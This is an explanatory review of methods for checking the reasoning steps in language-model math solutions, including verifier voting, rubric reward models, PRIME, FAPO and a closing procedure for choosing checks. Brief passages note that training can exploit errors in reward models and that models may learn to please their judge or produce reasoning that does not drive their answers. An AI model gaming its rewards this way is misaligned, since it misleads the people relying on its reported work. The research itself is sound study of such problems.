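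Condensing or rewriting a solution can also introduce errors. The verifier in the *OPV* study checks summaries of long reasoning instead of the full text. Wu and colleagues ran it on 674,000 solutions from a public training set whose makers had checked only the final answers. It flagged 53,700 of them in at least six of eight runs. Experts read 50 of the flagged solutions and found errors in 44. Of the other six, two were sound, but summarizing them had introduced logical gaps. The researchers estimate from these results that at least 7% of the solutions in the set contain errors.

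Longer reasoning helps a verifier more reliably than a majority vote does. In *Hard2Verify*, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised gpt-oss-120B's score on labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6, and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote among as many as 16 low-effort runs of gpt-oss-20B hardly changed its score.

Requiring every run of a verifier to accept a solution catches more flaws than taking a majority vote, but it also rejects more sound solutions. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row. Suppose one run catches a certain flaw 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound solution 10% of the time. If the runs are independent, a majority of five catches the flaw only 16% of the time. Requiring all five to accept catches it 83%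 of the time but rejects 41% of sound solutions. The system limits these wrong rejections with a separate step that reviews the verifier's objections and can discard mistaken ones. Repeating the check doesn't help with a flaw that the model never recognises.

### Rubrics written for each problem

With only general instructions, the verifier has to work out what a sound solution to a particular problem must contain. A rubric lists these requirements. For the circle, it could require the solution to use πr² as the area, so the verifier would only have to look for that formula.

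In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang and colleagues built a verifier called a rubric reward model in three phases:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem. The criteria target the six flaw types described earlier, for example by requiring solutions to check the conditions under which an operation is valid. They are also meant to fit any valid method. The researchers dropped problems where Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference.
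2. Several models wrote solutions, and Gemini scored each one from 0 to 10 against the rubric.
3. Qwen3-4B-Base learned to predict these scores from the problem, rubric and solution. It first imitated examples and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to Gemini's.

This model had an F1 score of 0.693 at identifying flawed solutions with right answers, compared with 0.549 for Qwen3-4B with a prompt that listed the flaw types and 0.381 for ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a process reward model.

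These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test solutions were flawed. If 38% were flawed, as in the researchers' annotated sample from Qwen3-4B-Outcome, a verifier that flagged every solution would score 0.55, about the same as the prompted verifier. If 20% were flawed, it would score 0.33. The researchers also chose the cut-off that gave each scoring model its best result, which was to treat anything short of full marks as flawed. Of the solutions the rubric model gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed.

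Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may come from Gemini rather than the rubrics, because the rubric model had learned from Gemini's scores and the two alternatives had not. They considered using Gemini to score solutions without rubrics, but estimated that scoring every step would take about 200 calls per problem, compared with one call to write a rubric. A control that needs fewer calls would be to have Gemini give each training solution a single score without a rubric, train the same small model on those scores, and compare it with the rubric model.

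A rubric also leaves out whatever its writer overlooked. If it lists πr² but not units, a verifier that follows it closely may pass a solution with the wrong units.

### Rewarding sound derivations in training

In the PRIME study, Wang and colleagues gave a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and a verifier judged its derivation sound, and 0 otherwise. They trained two Qwen3 base models with this reward, using GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, and compared it with a reward for which the same verifier judged only the final answer. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models.

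| Test | 8B, answer only | 8B, answer and derivation | 14B, answer only | 14B, answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.04% | 29.64% | 28.85% | 37.14% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.65% | 22.40% | 21.61% | 30.73% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 37.18% | 45.45% | 45.17% | 50.66% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 26.91% | 31.00% | 41.26% | 31.60% |
| Average of seven tests | 37.12% | 41.70% | 43.15% | 47.07% |

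The exception is SuperGPQA, where the 14B model lost almost 10 points. The derivation check probably isn't the only reason. The 14B model scored 40.44% on this test when the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was the verifier, and it scored 28.19% when the verifier was a rule-based program that looks only at answers. Results on SuperGPQA seem to vary a lot between training runs, so the other differences may be less certain than they look.

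All seven tests measure whether final answers are right, so the experiment shows that rewarding sound derivations can improve answers, but not that the trained models' derivations became sounder.

The benefit of checking steps also depends on the verifier. GPT-OSS-20B produced better averages when checking derivations (41.26% and 44.82%) than GPT-OSS-120B did when checking only answers. Qwen3-4B produced worse averages when checking derivations (34.40% and 42.20%), so training with a weak step checker can give worse results than training with a strong answer checker. Across five verifiers, Wang and colleagues found that a verifier's overall accuracy on PRIME closely predicted the trained models' averages, with R² values of 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.92 for the 14B model. However, five verifiers is a small sample, and adding the rule-based program from the same results table lowers these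 values to about 0.59 and 0.85.

Mang and colleagues did check derivations. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice, once with a reward for right answers and once with the rubric model's score as the reward. They then sampled up to 1,024 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one solution had the right answer and a derivation that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted. This measure, verified Pass@1024, rose from 26.7% to 62.6% (about 8 of the 30 problems to about 19).

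With so many samples, one mistake by the judge can make a failure count as a success. Gemini missed about 3% of the flawed solutions in the earlier comparison with human annotators. If a problem has 50 flawed solutions with right answers, and Gemini has an independent 3% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 78%. This could inflate both figures, and it favours whichever model reaches the right answer more often.

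Gemini had also written the rubrics and scored the training solutions, so the rubric-trained model may have partly learned to write solutions that Gemini scores highly. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones for both trained models and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. That is reassuring about individual verdicts, but a separate judge for the final test would have been better.

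The mix of flaws changed too. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer derivations, which give more chances for small mistakes.

### Partial credit and filtering

PRIME's reward treats a flawed solution with the right answer the same as a wrong answer. That can slow learning at the start, when a model may have few sound solutions to learn from. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that penalising flawed solutions as heavily as wrong answers improved a model's eventual AIME 2024 results but slowed its early gains. Their method gives a reward of 1 for a sound solution with the right answer, 0 for a flawed one with the right answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. Training then compares each reward with the average for a group of solutions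 to the same problem.

Suppose that early in training, a group of eight solutions has six with wrong answers and two with right answers but flawed reasoning. The average reward is −0.75, so training encourages the two flawed solutions. Later, a group might have six sound solutions, one flawed one and one with a wrong answer. The average is 0.625, so training discourages the same kind of flawed solution. Under PRIME's reward, all eight solutions in the first group would get 0, and a method that compares them with each other would learn nothing.

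Ding and colleagues needed a fast verifier for this, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find flaws in solutions with right answers. Its reward has a penalty that grows with the distance between the step it names and the true first error:

penalty = |named step − true step| / number of steps

A verifier can get the verdict right by guessing "flawed", but it receives less reward than if it also locates the error. All the training examples had correct answers, so the verifier could not tell sound solutions from flawed ones by judging the answer. Another model, Qwen3-32B, labeled the steps, and the verifier may also have learned that model's mistakes.

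Adding a process reward model's step scores directly to the reward is risky. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased and that training can exploit their errors. *Beyond Correctness* reports that simple combinations of step scores and answer rewards are unstable. Its method uses the step scores only to choose training examples, keeping right answers whose steps score well and wrong answers whose steps score badly. A solution with flawed steps still passes this filter if its answer is right and its steps score well.

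### Whether the derivation produced the answer

A model's derivation can be valid without being how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) measures this with two scores. For causal importance, the researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points and recorded how much the model's probability for its final answer changed. For sufficiency, they removed the final answer from the reasoning and asked a second model to derive it, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two results agree.

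Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks with rewards for right answers. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first. Adding either score to the reward raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. Training the model to imitate a small number of worked explanations before reinforcement learning also raised both scores, and with enough explanations, accuracy rose too.

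Neither score measures whether the steps are correct. In the radius-2 solution, a reader can get 4π from "2πr = 2π × 2" with or without the question, so the step can count as sufficient. The model may also have used the formula to reach its answer, which would make the step causally important. These rewards can discourage reasoning that contributes nothing to the answer, but a verifier still has to check whether the formula is true.

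### What step checking costs

The main drawback of checking steps is that verifiers reject some sound solutions. Ding and colleagues found that many models that caught most flawed solutions also objected to trivial matters, such as unsimplified fractions. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that a verifier that checks whether reasoning is complete tended instead to miss flaws. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the paper's checks on 17 solutions, and a manual review found GPT-5.4 right on 13. In 10 of those 13, the completeness verifier had overlooked a missing step. In two others, it had rejected a valid argument because the solution reused a pattern of reasoning without spelling out the analogy.

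Rejecting sound solutions does more damage in training. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of sound solutions that use a standard method but only 60% of sound solutions that use an unusual one. The average rewards are 0.95 and 0.60, so training steers the model away from the unusual method. Mang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk. Their rubric model stays fixed while the model it scores keeps improving, so it may undervalue valid arguments that the improved model finds.

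Whether step checking is worthwhile depends heavily on how common flawed derivations are. Let f be their share among right answers, d the share of them that the verifier catches, and r the share of sound solutions it wrongly rejects. Compared with accepting every right answer, step checking pays off when

cost of accepting a flawed solution / cost of rejecting a sound one > (1 − f)r / (f × d)

A verifier might catch 70% of flawed solutions and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. If 15% of right answers have flawed derivations, checking steps is worthwhile as long as accepting a flawed solution is at least about 0.8 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, so it is worthwhile even when the two mistakes are equally serious. If only 2% do, accepting a flawed solution must be at least seven times as bad.

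The more accurate verifiers on PRIME also generally used more computation, and Ding and colleagues considered a strong 32-billion-parameter model too slow to use during training.

### When judging the answer is enough

If people will use only the final answer, a flawed derivation matters only as a sign that the answer may be wrong. Comparing the answer with a trustworthy reference takes little compute and settles whether it is correct. If there is no such reference, the verifier can solve the problem without seeing the candidate, or commit to its own answer first, which almost eliminated the acceptance of wrong answers on problems it could reliably solve.

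A majority vote among sampled answers needs no verifier. In the *OPV* study, weighting the votes by how often the verifier accepted each solution raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by an average of 6.1 points for three weaker models and 2.3 points for four stronger ones. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 2.3 points is less than one problem, and the researchers ran 128 checks per problem to get it. Picking the solution the verifier rated highest did worse than a majority vote for two of the stronger models.

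Checking steps is better than judging only the answer when people need the derivation itself, as in teaching or proof, or when someone will reuse the method on other inputs. It is also useful when the verifier can't solve the problem and has no reference answer, provided it can still recognise a false step.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Decide what people will use.** If it is only the answer, use answer matching when there is a reliable reference. Otherwise, compare a majority vote with blind solving on problems whose answers are known, and stop there if either is accurate enough.
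2. **Set the standard.** Write down whether a missing justification, a harmless slip or an abandoned error is enough for rejection, and put the same rule in the prompt and in the guide for human annotators.
3. **Build a test from the real workload.** Collect right answers from the model that the verifier will judge, and have people identify the flawed derivations. Add sound solutions to the same problems. The flawed share found here supplies f in the cost comparison.
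4. **Compare prompts on half of the problems.** Try first-error and every-step prompts, with and without an instruction not to work out the final answer, and keep the reference hidden. Count a flawed solution as caught only if the verifier names a real error. Measure the winning prompt on the other half, because the best of several results on the first half will look better than it is.
5. **Add effort before adding runs.** Raise the reasoning effort first. If the verifier catches a flaw in some runs but not others, require several acceptances and have a second check review each objection.
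6. **Find out why flaws still get through.** Ask the verifier separately for the rule that the solution broke. If it doesn't know the rule, use a stronger model. If it knows the rule but doesn't apply it, try a rubric for each problem.
7. **Keep testing during training.** If the verifier supplies rewards, sample the trained model's solutions regularly and have people, or a model that played no part in the reward, judge the derivations. Look at rejected solutions as well as accepted ones, since those are where valid but unusual methods will turn up.
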